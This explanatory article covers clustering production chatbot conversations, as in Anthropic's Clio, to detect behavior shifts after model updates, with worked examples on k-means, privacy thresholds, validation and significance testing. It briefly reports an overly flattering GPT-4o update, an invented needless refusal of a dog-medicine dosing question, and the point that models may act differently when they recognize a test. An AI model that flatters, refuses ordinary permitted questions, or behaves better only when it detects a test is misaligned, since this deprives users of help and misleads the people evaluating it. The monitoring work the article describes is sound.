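# Clustering production conversations to detect behavior shifts after a model update

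## Why look at real conversations after a model update?

Companies that run AI chat assistants have records of what people ask and how the model replies. Several now use a language model to summarize large samples of these conversations and group similar summaries into clusters, which analysts can count and describe without reading individual conversations. Most published results from this method concern usage, such as how much of it is programming. A company can also cluster conversations from before and after a model update to look for kinds of request that the model now handles differently.

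Suppose a company replaces the model behind its assistant. The new model has passed all the company's tests, which cover mathematics, coding, dangerous requests and ordinary medical questions. A dog owner then asks how much of a common antihistamine a 12-kilogram dog can have. The old model gave a range and suggested calling the vet, but the new one refuses to discuss doses for animals at all. The tests missed this because they included the question only for an adult human, which the new model still answers. A few owners complain, but most just close the window. The company's overall refusal rate barely changes because questions about dog medicine are a small share of the traffic.

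### What tests written in advance leave out

The dog owner is invented, but companies have released faulty updates in a similar way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update had good test results, but OpenAI had not tested it for sycophancy, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users excessively. A year later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added a line on brevity to the instructions of its programming tool after weeks of testing had shown no regressions. It removed the line four days later because coding quality had suffered, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

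Benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) "can only test for issues we think to look for", as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) write in *Clio*. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes two more weaknesses. Test writers choose prompts with a particular failure in mind, so the results are a poor guide to how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Models can also often tell a test from a real user. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, the model labeled almost everything from programming benchmarks such as SWE-Bench as a test, compared with 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT traffic. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognizes a test, its good scores are weak evidence of how it will behave with real users.

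An A/B test gives a small share of users the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. This avoids artificial prompts, but someone still has to decide in advance what to measure. OpenAI's measures for such tests include thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to like it.

Anthropic says user reports eventually led it to diagnose its 2026 problems, but such reports come late and mixed with noise. The company began investigating in early March, could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and resolved the last of three faults on April 20.

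NIST, the US standards agency, calls monitoring after release a "crucial practice" for confident adoption of AI. The methods are less settled. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on them.

### Why staff cannot simply read the traffic

Production conversations, which are exchanges between real users and a deployed model, contain evidence that a test set lacks, but there are far too many to read. ChatGPT users alone were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. At ten seconds per message, reading one day's messages would take roughly 870,000 people working eight hours each.

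If staff read a random sample of conversations instead, they would notice changes in common behavior but probably miss rare ones, such as a refusal to answer the dog owner's question about medicine. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns medicine for pets, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of containing even one. Staff who did find a single refusal would have nothing to compare it to, so they would not recognize it as a change.

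Users also share sensitive personal and business information with assistants, so companies restrict their own employees' access to conversations, which can make faults harder to diagnose. After three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that privacy controls had kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the faults (quoted in Willison, 2025). Tamkin and colleagues also object to human review because the work would be repetitive and some of the content would distress reviewers.

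### Changes in the model and changes in its users

A model update is any change to what a company serves its users. The familiar case is new weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as in the GPT-4o release of April 2025. An update can also be a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's line on brevity was one such change. It can also be new serving code, the software that runs the model, which is where the bugs of 2025 were. The definition has to cover all three because in each case users notice that the same question now gets a different kind of reply.

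A behavior shift is a change in how the model responds to the same kind of request, such as the new refusals about dog medicine. It can be a fault or an intended improvement. A usage shift is a change in who uses the model or what they ask of it. For example, if the model has always declined to write graded essays and more students ask for them during exams, total refusals will rise even though the model responds to each request as it did before.

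An update can change both how the model responds and what users ask it. OpenAI treats the change in prompts as a major concern for its forecasts of model behavior, since any release changes the mix of prompts, especially where users adapt to new capabilities. A company that compares only its total refusal rate before and after an update cannot tell whether a difference comes from the model or from the prompts.

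### From public datasets to Clio

Researchers outside AI companies have mostly worked with public collections of chats, chiefly LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) and WildChat (2024). According to OpenAI, the WildChat conversations come from people who received free access to ChatGPT models and explicitly agreed to the release of their de-identified transcripts. Anyone can read these collections, so they are good for trying out a method and checking its output by hand.

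WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are a weaker guide to any particular company's traffic. Tamkin and colleagues compared both datasets with conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Coding was popular in all three, but WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) had outside researchers test their questions on WildChat first, and some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. A more basic problem for studying updates is that a dataset collected before an update contains no conversations with the updated model.

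Anthropic made Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", public in December 2024. The company compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without revealing any individual's searches. In a first analysis of one million Claude.ai conversations, web and mobile app development made up over 10 percent, and the thousands of smaller clusters included dream interpretation and crossword hints. Anthropic had already used Clio around the October 2024 launch of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Staff clustered conversations that used this ability and looked for harms that earlier testing had not anticipated.

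The system has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according to a note on the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). The research paper and Google's later work on the same problem use the older name, Clio. Anthropic also let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design studies for the system in 2026, and each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that METR's sample came from a period spanning a model release, so that METR could compare usage before and after.

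Other companies have published comparable work. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) at OpenAI had AI judges find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, diagnose what the model had done wrong and cluster the diagnoses. This procedure reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Microsoft Research's *Semantic Telemetry* uses a language model to create labels from summaries of chats and then apply them to new chats. A study of Copilot in Bing labeled five million chats this way. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) at Google present a clustering system with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes what the system publishes.

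### Ten conversations in three groups

In Clio, a language model first reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what task the user is working on and whether the assistant refused. Anthropic calls each question a facet. Yes-or-no answers only need counting, but free-text answers, such as "the user wants a cover letter for a nursing job", need grouping first because their wording varies.

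To group them, another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers. With only two numbers each, the ten conversations become points on a sheet of graph paper:

| Task | Conversations | Positions | Center of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing spreadsheet formulas | 1 to 4 | (1, 8), (1, 9), (2, 8), (2, 9) | (1.5, 8.5) |
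| Writing cover letters | 5 to 8 | (8, 8), (8, 9), (9, 8), (9, 9) | (8.5, 8.5) |
| Medicine for dogs | 9 and 10 | (5, 1), (6, 2) | (5.5, 1.5) |

An algorithm called k-means finds the groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, which is three here. The algorithm starts from provisional centers, such as the positions of conversations 1, 5 and 9. It assigns every point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until no point changes group. With these ten conversations, the centers reach the values in the table after one round, and the second round changes nothing. A language model then writes a title for each group.

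The choice of k matters because too few groups can hide a topic. If the analyst had asked for two groups, the tightest division would have put the dog owners' conversations in with the cover letters, and the analyst could not have told from a title such as "Writing job applications" that they were there.

Adding a refusal facet makes the change visible. The old model refused nothing in ten similar conversations from before the update. After the update, the model refused both requests in the dog medicine cluster and none of the four in each of the other two clusters. The advantage of clustering over a test is that the analyst didn't have to suspect dog medicine in advance, though they did have to ask about refusals. If the only facet had been the user's task, the clusters would have looked the same in both weeks, and the method would have missed the change while describing the topic accurately.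 Clustering frees the analyst from guessing where a behavior has changed, but much less from guessing what kind of behavior to ask about.

Before anyone sees the result, each cluster must meet an aggregation threshold, which is a minimum number of conversations and of distinct accounts. If the threshold is three of each, the dog-medicine group is dropped from the output, which is called suppression. (Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small, which keeps their conversations in the output under a broader title.) The two remaining groups contain no refusals from before or after the update. With only ten conversations, the overall count would still reveal the change, since refusals rose from zero to two. In a sample of 250,000, though, two extra refusals are only 0.0008 percent of the conversations.

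### A rule that hides small groups hides small changes

The minimum cluster size is there because a cluster can expose people even when its title names nobody. Anthropic explains that topics with few conversations might be specific to individuals, and Tamkin and colleagues extend the concern to small groups and organizations, such as a village of a hundred people or a business with fifteen staff. The minimum removes small clusters about people whom a reader could identify, but it also removes harmless requests that few people happen to make.

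How much this conceals depends on the minimum a company sets. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT usage ran some of its queries in a secure environment that returned results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to the United Nations University. With that minimum and a sample of 250,000 conversations, any kind of request that makes up less than 0.04 percent of the sample would always drop out. On a service with ten million conversations a day, 0.04 percent is 4,000 conversations, and the model could start refusing all of them without the change appearing in any cluster.

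When Anthropic investigates misuse, it makes an exception for safety: it does not apply the thresholds, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. A needless refusal about dog medicine is not misuse, so it would probably be part of the ordinary analyses, where the thresholds apply.

Anthropic also plans to raise the minimums "substantially" in future studies. In 2026 it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters that its outside researchers had received. The specialists identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic judged that the most effective remedy was to require more users in each cluster. That will make it harder to trace a cluster to the people or tools behind it. For samples of the same size, a behavior shift will also have to affect more users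 before it can appear as its own cluster.

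## How does Clio turn conversations into clusters?

Clio groups conversations the way the ten points on graph paper were grouped, but it works with hundreds of thousands of them and uses language models to summarize, name and check the results. Tamkin and colleagues published the prompts and most of the settings in December 2024. Anthropic described the prompts in use in 2026 as "substantially the same". The models have probably changed, since the company planned to keep moving Clio to its latest ones.

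### Which conversations go in

Tamkin and colleagues sampled in two ways. For their overview of Claude.ai, they drew conversations at random, so each had the same chance of selection regardless of length. For their comparison of languages, they drew individual replies by the model and kept each one with everything that came before it. If they drew several replies from the same conversation, they kept only the latest. Long conversations take up more of this second sample because every reply is another chance of selection.

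Sampling replies instead of conversations can make a change in the model's behavior look like a change in usage after a model update. Suppose a new model asks a clarifying question before it starts work, and the typical spreadsheet conversation grows from two replies to four. An analyst who samples replies will find nearly twice as many spreadsheet conversations as before, although no more people are asking about spreadsheets. Sampling replies also cuts each transcript off at the reply drawn, so the analyst can't see what the model did later in the conversation.

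An analyst can also narrow the sample with a screener, a model that answers a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used one to pick out conversations related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely", and clustered only those.

### One summary per conversation

A language model then answers the facet questions. In 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model. One standard facet is the user's overall request. The prompt supplies the first words of the answer, called a prefill ("The user's overall request for the assistant is to"), and the model completes the sentence. The prompt instructs the model to write at most two sentences in English, leave out names, places and other proper nouns, and avoid mentioning the chatbot.

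Several of the paper's examples come from the public WildChat collection, so readers can compare the conversation with Clio's summary. In one, a user pasted in a quiz question, marked "(1 Point)", about which issue the colonists did not have with England. The summary says the user wanted the assistant to "answer multiple-choice questions about historical events related to the colonies". This is accurate, but it leaves out the point value, the only sign that this might be graded work. It also doesn't describe the assistant's reply.

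### From summaries to named clusters

The embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 converts each summary into 768 numbers, and k-means uses these to group the summaries into k clusters. For a large sample, k can be in the thousands. Anthropic does not publish the exact values of k, because people planning coordinated misuse could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed by not forming its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as lying along a continuum rather than in well-separated groups, so the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary and will change if the same data is clustered again.

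A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, names each cluster. It reads 50 summaries chosen at random from the cluster and, for contrast, the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its center. Given only summaries of history quizzes, the model might name the cluster "Help with homework". Nearby summaries about history essays give it a reason to mention the quiz format. The colonists question ended up in a cluster named "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics".

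Fifty summaries are a small sample of a large cluster. If 2 percent of the conversations in a cluster share an unusual feature, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them is among the fifty. Even if one is, the model is prompted to write a name that fits most of the summaries, not just one or two. An analyst who reads only the names will therefore miss a change that affects a small part of a cluster.

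Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in levels. It embeds the cluster names and descriptions and uses k-means to sort them into neighborhoods of about 40, which keeps each list short enough for a model to read. The model proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, merges duplicates across neighborhoods, assigns every cluster to its best category and then renames the categories to fit their contents. Clio repeats this until it reaches the desired number of categories at the top. The number of clusters n shrinks by the same target ratio at each of the L levels:

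n(level) / n(level below) = (n(top) / n(base))^(1/(L − 1))

With 1,000 clusters at the base, 10 at the top and three levels, the ratio is the square root of 1/100, or 1/10, so the middle level has about 100. For the colonists question, the levels were as follows:

| Level | Name of the cluster |
|---|---|
| Top | Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development |
| Middle | Create or answer multiple-choice questions on various subjects |
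| Base | Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics |

Top-level names can be even vaguer. A question about reducing the load on a graphics processor and one about epistemology both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Anyone looking for a behavior shift needs to look at the base-level clusters, because a change in history quizzes would barely affect the average for all academic work.

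The whole process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it would cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation (tokens are the word fragments AI companies charge by). Reading and summarizing the conversations costs $45.00, naming the clusters $3.75 and building the hierarchy six cents. The estimate covers one open-ended facet. The published prompt contains one question at a time, so Clio has to read the sample again for each further facet. On the same assumptions, fifteen facets for 250,000 conversations would have cost less than $2,000.

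### Four layers of privacy protection

Clio has four safeguards to protect users' privacy. The model that summarizes conversations is instructed to leave out private details. The aggregation threshold then removes small clusters. The model that names the clusters is also instructed to omit private information. Finally, another model, the privacy auditor, checks every cluster name and description, and Clio removes those that are still too specific.

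The auditor rates text from 1 to 5. A text that could identify an individual gets a 1, and one that names a small company gets a 2. A 3 means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a 5 means nothing in the text is identifying.

Tamkin and colleagues used the same auditor to measure how much private content remained at each stage. About 10 percent of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5 percent of summaries. Among the cluster descriptions, which are what analysts see, none scored 3 or below. (The paper's text gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but its list of experiments has 25,000.)

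The auditor correctly judged 98 percent of 1,237 test descriptions. The researchers had planted fictional private details in roughly half of them. This is good evidence that the auditor catches names and addresses, but weaker evidence that it catches subtler clues, because Claude models wrote and graded the descriptions and may share blind spots. The paper warns that safeguards could fail together.

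In research runs, Anthropic's employees cannot read the raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* This protects users, but an analyst who doubts a cluster cannot read its conversations to check it. A separate version of Clio for safety investigations has different rules.

### How well Clio recovers topics

Since analysts cannot check clusters themselves, much depends on the tests that Tamkin and colleagues ran in advance:

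| What they tested | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary reflect the conversation? | 100 random conversations and 100 that safety systems had flagged | 96% accurate (93% of random, 98% of flagged) |
| Does the conversation belong in its cluster? | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 3% misplaced |
| Does Clio recover known topics? | 19,476 synthetic chats in 20 categories | 94% correct |
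| Does it recover concerning topics? | 19,488 synthetic chats in 18 categories | 84% correct |

Reviewers checked the summaries and cluster assignments by hand. For ordinary traffic, the 93 percent figure is more relevant than the combined one. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations covering several topics left out some of the topics. When a conversation included harmful requests, the summary usually included those and left out the rest.

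For the synthetic chats, the researchers wrote broad categories, such as financial planning, and Claude generated narrower topics and conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of them. Accuracy was above 92 percent in every language and lowest in Georgian, compared with 5 percent for random guessing.

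The researchers suspect that accuracy fell on concerning topics partly because Claude is evasive about such material. That evasiveness may have affected both the test chats and Clio's handling of them. Some categories, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, also overlapped.

These are good results for sorting conversations into broad subjects, but finding a small, specific change is harder. In this test, a chat about medicine for dogs would have counted as correct anywhere under a heading such as health. Each category also had about a thousand chats, so the 94 percent result is little evidence about topics with a few dozen chats. Tamkin and colleagues list rare topics among the cases that embeddings and k-means may group badly.

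### Why clusters of requests miss changes in the answers

Suppose an update makes the model decline quiz questions that look like graded work. Someone pastes in the colonists question again, and the model refuses. The facet is still about what the user wanted, and the prefill still begins with the user's request, so the summary will be much the same as before. The conversation will join the same kind of cluster, with the same kind of name. A larger sample or a higher k would not reveal the change, because the summary already leaves out the model's reply.

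A few summaries will probably mention the model's behavior, but not reliably enough to count. The instructions for summaries include one sample answer that mentions the AI system refused and another that says it took several attempts to get the right answer. Users may also react to the refusal by rewording the question or by no longer bringing their quizzes. The clusters would then change, but an analyst would see different requests and might conclude that users had lost interest.

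The analyst can add a refusal facet to the clusters of requests, as with the dog medicine. Clio's map can then color each cluster by its share of refusals, so the history quizzes would stand out. Alternatively, the analyst can ask an open question about each conversation, such as how the assistant handled the request, and cluster the answers. This could reveal changes the analyst had not thought to count, such as a habit of lecturing students about cheating.

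Even a correct answer to the refusal question can be counted under the wrong topic, because each conversation goes into only one cluster of requests. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations covered several topics. If a user spends an hour on a cover letter and then asks about their dog's medicine, a refusal of the second request may be counted in the cover-letter cluster.

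### When the question is about the model's behavior

The accuracy figures above do not apply to questions of this kind. Anthropic states in a footnote that the figures come from facets about each conversation's topic. The 2024 paper did not validate facets that judge the model's behavior or the user's emotions, and Anthropic advises against citing its figures to support them. The paper did check ratings of how concerning a conversation was, which correlated well with human ratings (0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking). But a conversation can be concerning because of what the user asked, even if the model responded well.

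Small differences in a facet's wording can change the results a great deal. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), one of the three outside studies of Claude conversations, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford tested each draft facet on ten WildChat conversations. At first, Claude's labels matched their own only 56 percent of the time, so they revised the questions until the labels matched on every conversation. Better wording helped, but the final 100 percent doesn't independently measure accuracy, because they had tuned the questions to those same conversations. The sample is also so small that a facet with 80 percent accuracy would get all ten right about one time in nine by luck.

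Shao and colleagues also used normalized entropy to check whether the labels were spread across the categories. This measure is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. Most facets did well, and the four they highlight scored 0.75 to 0.80. The check can expose a useless facet that gives every conversation the same label, but labels assigned at random would score close to 1. The researchers could not check any labels against the Claude conversations.

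*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own teams reword their questions many times over several weeks. The outside research groups could not do this because each round would have needed another privacy review. In the Oxford researchers' study, Anthropic removed one facet because it suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading clusters.

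Claude can also give an answer that the conversation doesn't support, simply because the facet requires one. In Anthropic's example, the facet is each user's attitude toward running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, since reading is stationary. Similarly, if the facet is what the assistant did wrong, Claude will find a fault in every conversation, including those where the assistant did nothing wrong, and problems will look universal in the clusters.

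The company recommends adding an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first. Shao and colleagues did both when they studied friction, their term for anything that slows a user's progress. They first screened each conversation for friction, then asked a follow-up question that allowed the answer "No friction detected." However, the prefill for that question was "The friction occurs when", which makes it hard to answer that there was none. The screening step was therefore the main protection against forced answers. It used a broad definition of friction that included clarification loops and unmet expectations, and it flagged about half of all conversations. A narrower definition would have flagged fewer.

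A model rating on a numerical scale can similarly default to the middle value, so Shao and colleagues changed three of their scales from 1–5 to 1–6 to discourage it from choosing 3.

Anthropic also warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". Part of the cause is a prompt written to help find misuse, which includes the line "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". Claude also tends to name even minor problems when asked to characterize a conversation. The cluster's name can exaggerate the problem further, making the cluster sound worse than its typical conversation. The name may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", or a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence".

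This can make an improvement look like a fault. Suppose users have complained that the old model hedged too much, and the company trains the new one to state well-established facts plainly. After the update, a cluster about overconfident answers appears. The cluster reflects a real change, but its name wrongly suggests that the change is bad. Because of such problems, Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains.

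Fixed categories also need validation, but they are easier to validate. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a test of how well Claude identifies whether it pushed back against the user or refused a request in a conversation. Three people labeled a total of 100 conversations, and Claude's answers agreed with theirs 89.8 percent of the time. The conversations came from users who chose to share them, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. They may therefore contain more obvious disputes than ordinary traffic, which would make them easier to label.

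Even with agreement of about 90 percent, a classifier can substantially understate a change in something uncommon. Suppose it is wrong about 10 percent of refusals and 10 percent of other conversations. If the model refuses in 5 percent of conversations, the classifier will label 14 percent as refusals, with 4.5 points from real refusals and 9.5 from false alarms. If an update doubles the true rate to 10 percent, the measured rate rises only to 18 percent, an increase of less than a third.

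The comparison also depends on the classifier making the same errors before and after the update. A new model might refuse more gently, by changing the subject or offering something else. If the classifier detected only 60 percent of these refusals, the reported rate after the update would be 15 percent, almost unchanged from the original 14.

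## How can clusters from before and after an update be compared?

Separate clustering runs would produce different clusters even if the users and the model had stayed the same. Anthropic warns researchers that two runs "on the same data will produce different clusterings". An analyst therefore can't measure a shift by clustering a week of conversations from before the update, clustering another week from after it, and subtracting one set of cluster sizes from the other.

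### Why two runs disagree

Some of the variation comes from the language model, which words its summaries a little differently each time. More comes from k-means, because its result depends on the provisional centers it starts from. On the graph paper, starting from conversations 1, 5 and 9 gave one group per task. If the algorithm starts from conversations 1, 2 and 5, it settles on these groups instead:

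| Conversations | Tasks | Center of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Fixing spreadsheet formulas | (1.5, 8) |
| 2 and 4 | Fixing spreadsheet formulas | (1.5, 9) |
| 5 to 10 | Writing cover letters and medicine for dogs | (7.5, 6.2) |

An analyst who compared the two results would think that dog medicine had disappeared and that spreadsheets had split into two topics. K-means software usually runs from several starting positions and keeps the tightest grouping, which would prevent this mistake with ten points. But with thousands of clusters and no clear gaps between them, many different groupings are about equally tight.

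The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree on which items belong together. It is 1 for identical groupings, about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance, and 0.41 for the two groupings of the ten conversations. *AgentGrad* (2026) reports an index of 0.52 for one dataset and 0.41 for another when a language model grouped the same items five times. *TriTopic* (2026) reports about 0.72 for repeated runs of standard topic-modeling software. These figures are not for Clio, but they are low enough to make subtraction unsafe.

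### Clustering both periods together

The analyst can pool equal samples from both periods, cluster them in a single run, and count how many conversations in each cluster come from each period. This avoids having to match two sets of clusters, and any oddity in the clusters affects both periods alike.

An analyst can compare two numbers for each cluster of requests before and after the update. The cluster's share of all conversations mainly reflects what people ask for. The rate of a behavior within the cluster, such as refusals per hundred conversations, more directly reflects what the model does, although a change in users can affect it too.

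Joint clustering can still blur a change. Suppose the ten conversations from after the update are pooled with ten from before at the same positions, and k-means again starts badly. In the group that mixes cover letters and dog medicine, none of the six earlier conversations are refusals, but two of the six later ones are. The change is still visible, but the refusal rate seems to have risen to 33 percent in job applications when it actually rose to 100 percent in dog medicine.

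Tamkin and colleagues also note that several clusters may describe the same behavior. If the cluster "decline to give a dose" grows while "refuse medication advice" shrinks, the model may not have changed. An analyst should check neighboring clusters and rerun the clustering from different starting points to see which findings recur.

A company also can't use joint runs to follow a cluster through several updates, because each run produces its own set of clusters. The clusters from a comparison of March and April, for example, will not match those from a comparison of April and May.

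### Keeping the old clusters

To track clusters over time, the analyst can keep the cluster centers from before the update and assign each new conversation to the nearest one, much as Microsoft's Semantic Telemetry reuses its labels.

The weakness is that every new conversation has to join an old cluster, even if it resembles none of them. Suppose people start using the updated model to plan holidays, and their conversations are at (6, 6) on the graph paper. The nearest center belongs to the cover letters, so the analyst would mistake them for growth in job applications. The analyst can partly fix this by setting aside conversations that are unusually far from every center and clustering them separately. The holiday conversations are 3.5 units from the cover letter center, while every real cover letter is 0.7 units away.

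*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of customer feedback, found that using a fixed set of themes made repeated analyses more stable. Its authors warn that rebuilding the themes could bring the instability back, and that a stable analysis can repeat the same mistake every time.

### Counting with fixed categories

Anthropic advises using fixed categories to measure a shift and clusters to explain it. An analyst following this advice would check each conversation from both periods for a refusal and compare the two refusal rates. They would then pool the refusals from both periods and cluster them by what the user had asked.

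This order also helps with rare changes. If dog medicine makes up 0.01 percent of traffic, a sample of 250,000 conversations contains about 25 on the subject. Suppose the old model refused 5,000 requests in its sample, and the new one refuses 5,025 because it now refuses the 25 about dog medicine. The change in the total would be too small to notice. In a joint clustering of all 500,000 conversations, the ones about dog medicine would probably end up in a larger cluster about pets. If only the 10,025 refusals are clustered, the 25 about dog medicine are much more likely to form their own cluster, though it would still have to meet the aggregation threshold.

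The drawback is that someone has to choose the categories in advance. An "other" category helps a little, since unexpected growth in it is a reason to examine the conversations it contains.

Anthropic (2026) followed a report on usage in November 2025 with one on February 5 to 12, 2026, reusing an existing set of measures. Claude Opus 4.6 was released that week, so the sample may include conversations with both old and new models. An analyst studying an update therefore needs to sort conversations by the model version that answered them rather than by date alone.

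### Having a model describe the difference

Counting may show that a cluster changed without showing how, so researchers have used language models to describe such differences. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to read samples from two collections of text and propose statements that were more often true of one than of the other, such as "is military-related". Another model checked the statements on a larger sample. The best version produced a description similar to a human's on 76 percent of 54 tasks.

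*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a preview, on 1,000 WildChat prompts. For each prompt, a language model listed differences between the two replies. The researchers embedded and clustered these differences, and a model summarized each cluster as a hypothesis, for example, that the preview uses tables to organize information. A judge model then tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

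The method found changes that Google had not documented, and the researchers confirmed two of them by counting. The share of replies with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with equations in LaTeX math notation rose from 5.2 to 11.1 percent.

It missed a subtler change in another model, which earlier researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman. The model's replies to the WildChat prompts never showed this assumption, so comparing those replies could not have revealed it.

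In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found differences at between half and an eighth of the cost. They passed each text through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into interpretable features, and counted how many texts in each collection activated each feature. When Kempf and colleagues tried a version of this on the Gemini models, its output described the new tables as increased use of pipe and hyphen characters, which is correct but less helpful to someone deciding whether the change matters.

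Kempf and colleagues could compare replies to identical prompts. Production conversations from before and after an update contain different prompts, so differences between the replies may come from the users rather than the model. Joint clustering reduces this problem because the requests within a cluster are similar, though not identical. An analyst could ask a facet question about the model's replies, give a language model twenty answers from each period in the same cluster, and ask it how the two sets differ. The analyst could then test the proposed difference on the remaining answers.

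### How many conversations a comparison needs

Two samples will almost never give exactly the same rate, even from an unchanged model. The standard test for two proportions compares the difference with what chance would produce. Suppose x1 of n1 conversations before the update show a behavior, and x2 of n2 after it. The rates are r1 = x1/n1 and r2 = x2/n2, and the pooled rate is r = (x1 + x2)/(n1 + n2). Then:

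z = (r2 − r1) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n1 + 1/n2)]

If the true rates are equal, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95 percent of comparisons. A value outside this range is significant at the 5 percent level. For rare behaviors and equal sample sizes, z is close to (x2 − x1)/√(x1 + x2). A rise from 24 conversations to 47 gives a z of 23/√71, or about 2.7.

The analyst can also work out in advance how many conversations they need from each period to detect a change from a true rate of p1 to p2:

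n = (a + b)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Here a is 1.96 for the 5 percent significance level, and b is 0.84 for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of that size. For a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 percent, n is about 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or 235,000. At that size, the sample from before the update would contain about 24 conversations with the behavior, and the sample from after it would contain about 47.

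| Rate before | Rate after | Conversations per period, one test | Conversations per period, 2,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 770,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 24,000 | 77,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 7,500 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 160,000 | 530,000 |

The formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable change, the smallest change that a comparison will usually find at a given sample size. If half of METR's roughly 250,000 conversations came from before the model release and half from after, a behavior that started at 0.01 percent would have to reach about 0.025 percent before a single test would usually detect it.

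The same formula works within a cluster, where n is the number of conversations in that cluster. To detect a rise in refusals from 5 to 15 percent, the analyst needs about 140 conversations on the topic from each period. If the topic makes up 0.01 percent of traffic, that means sampling about 1.4 million conversations per period. If the model instead goes from refusing no questions about dog medicine to refusing all of them, five conversations on the topic from each period are enough for a single test.

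### Testing thousands of clusters

An analyst who tests 2,000 clusters at the 5 percent level should expect about 100 to look significant even if the update changed nothing. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent. With 2,000 tests, each cluster is tested at the 0.0025 percent level, and the value of a in the formula rises from 1.96 to 4.21. The rise from 24 conversations to 47 is then no longer significant, and detecting a doubling from 0.01 percent of conversations takes about 770,000 conversations per period.

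Clustering both samples on one facet would cost about $750 at the 2024 prices Tamkin and colleagues gave, which a large company could afford. But each additional facet adds tests. Comparing 2,000 clusters on fifteen yes-or-no facets would take 30,000 tests.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among everything the analyst reports. For each cluster, the analyst calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. The analyst ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than (k/m) × 5 percent, and reports the clusters up to that rank.

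With 2,000 clusters, the limit at rank 40 is 0.1 percent, forty times the Bonferroni limit. At rank 1 the two limits are the same. The procedure therefore helps when an update changes many clusters but hardly helps when it changes only one.

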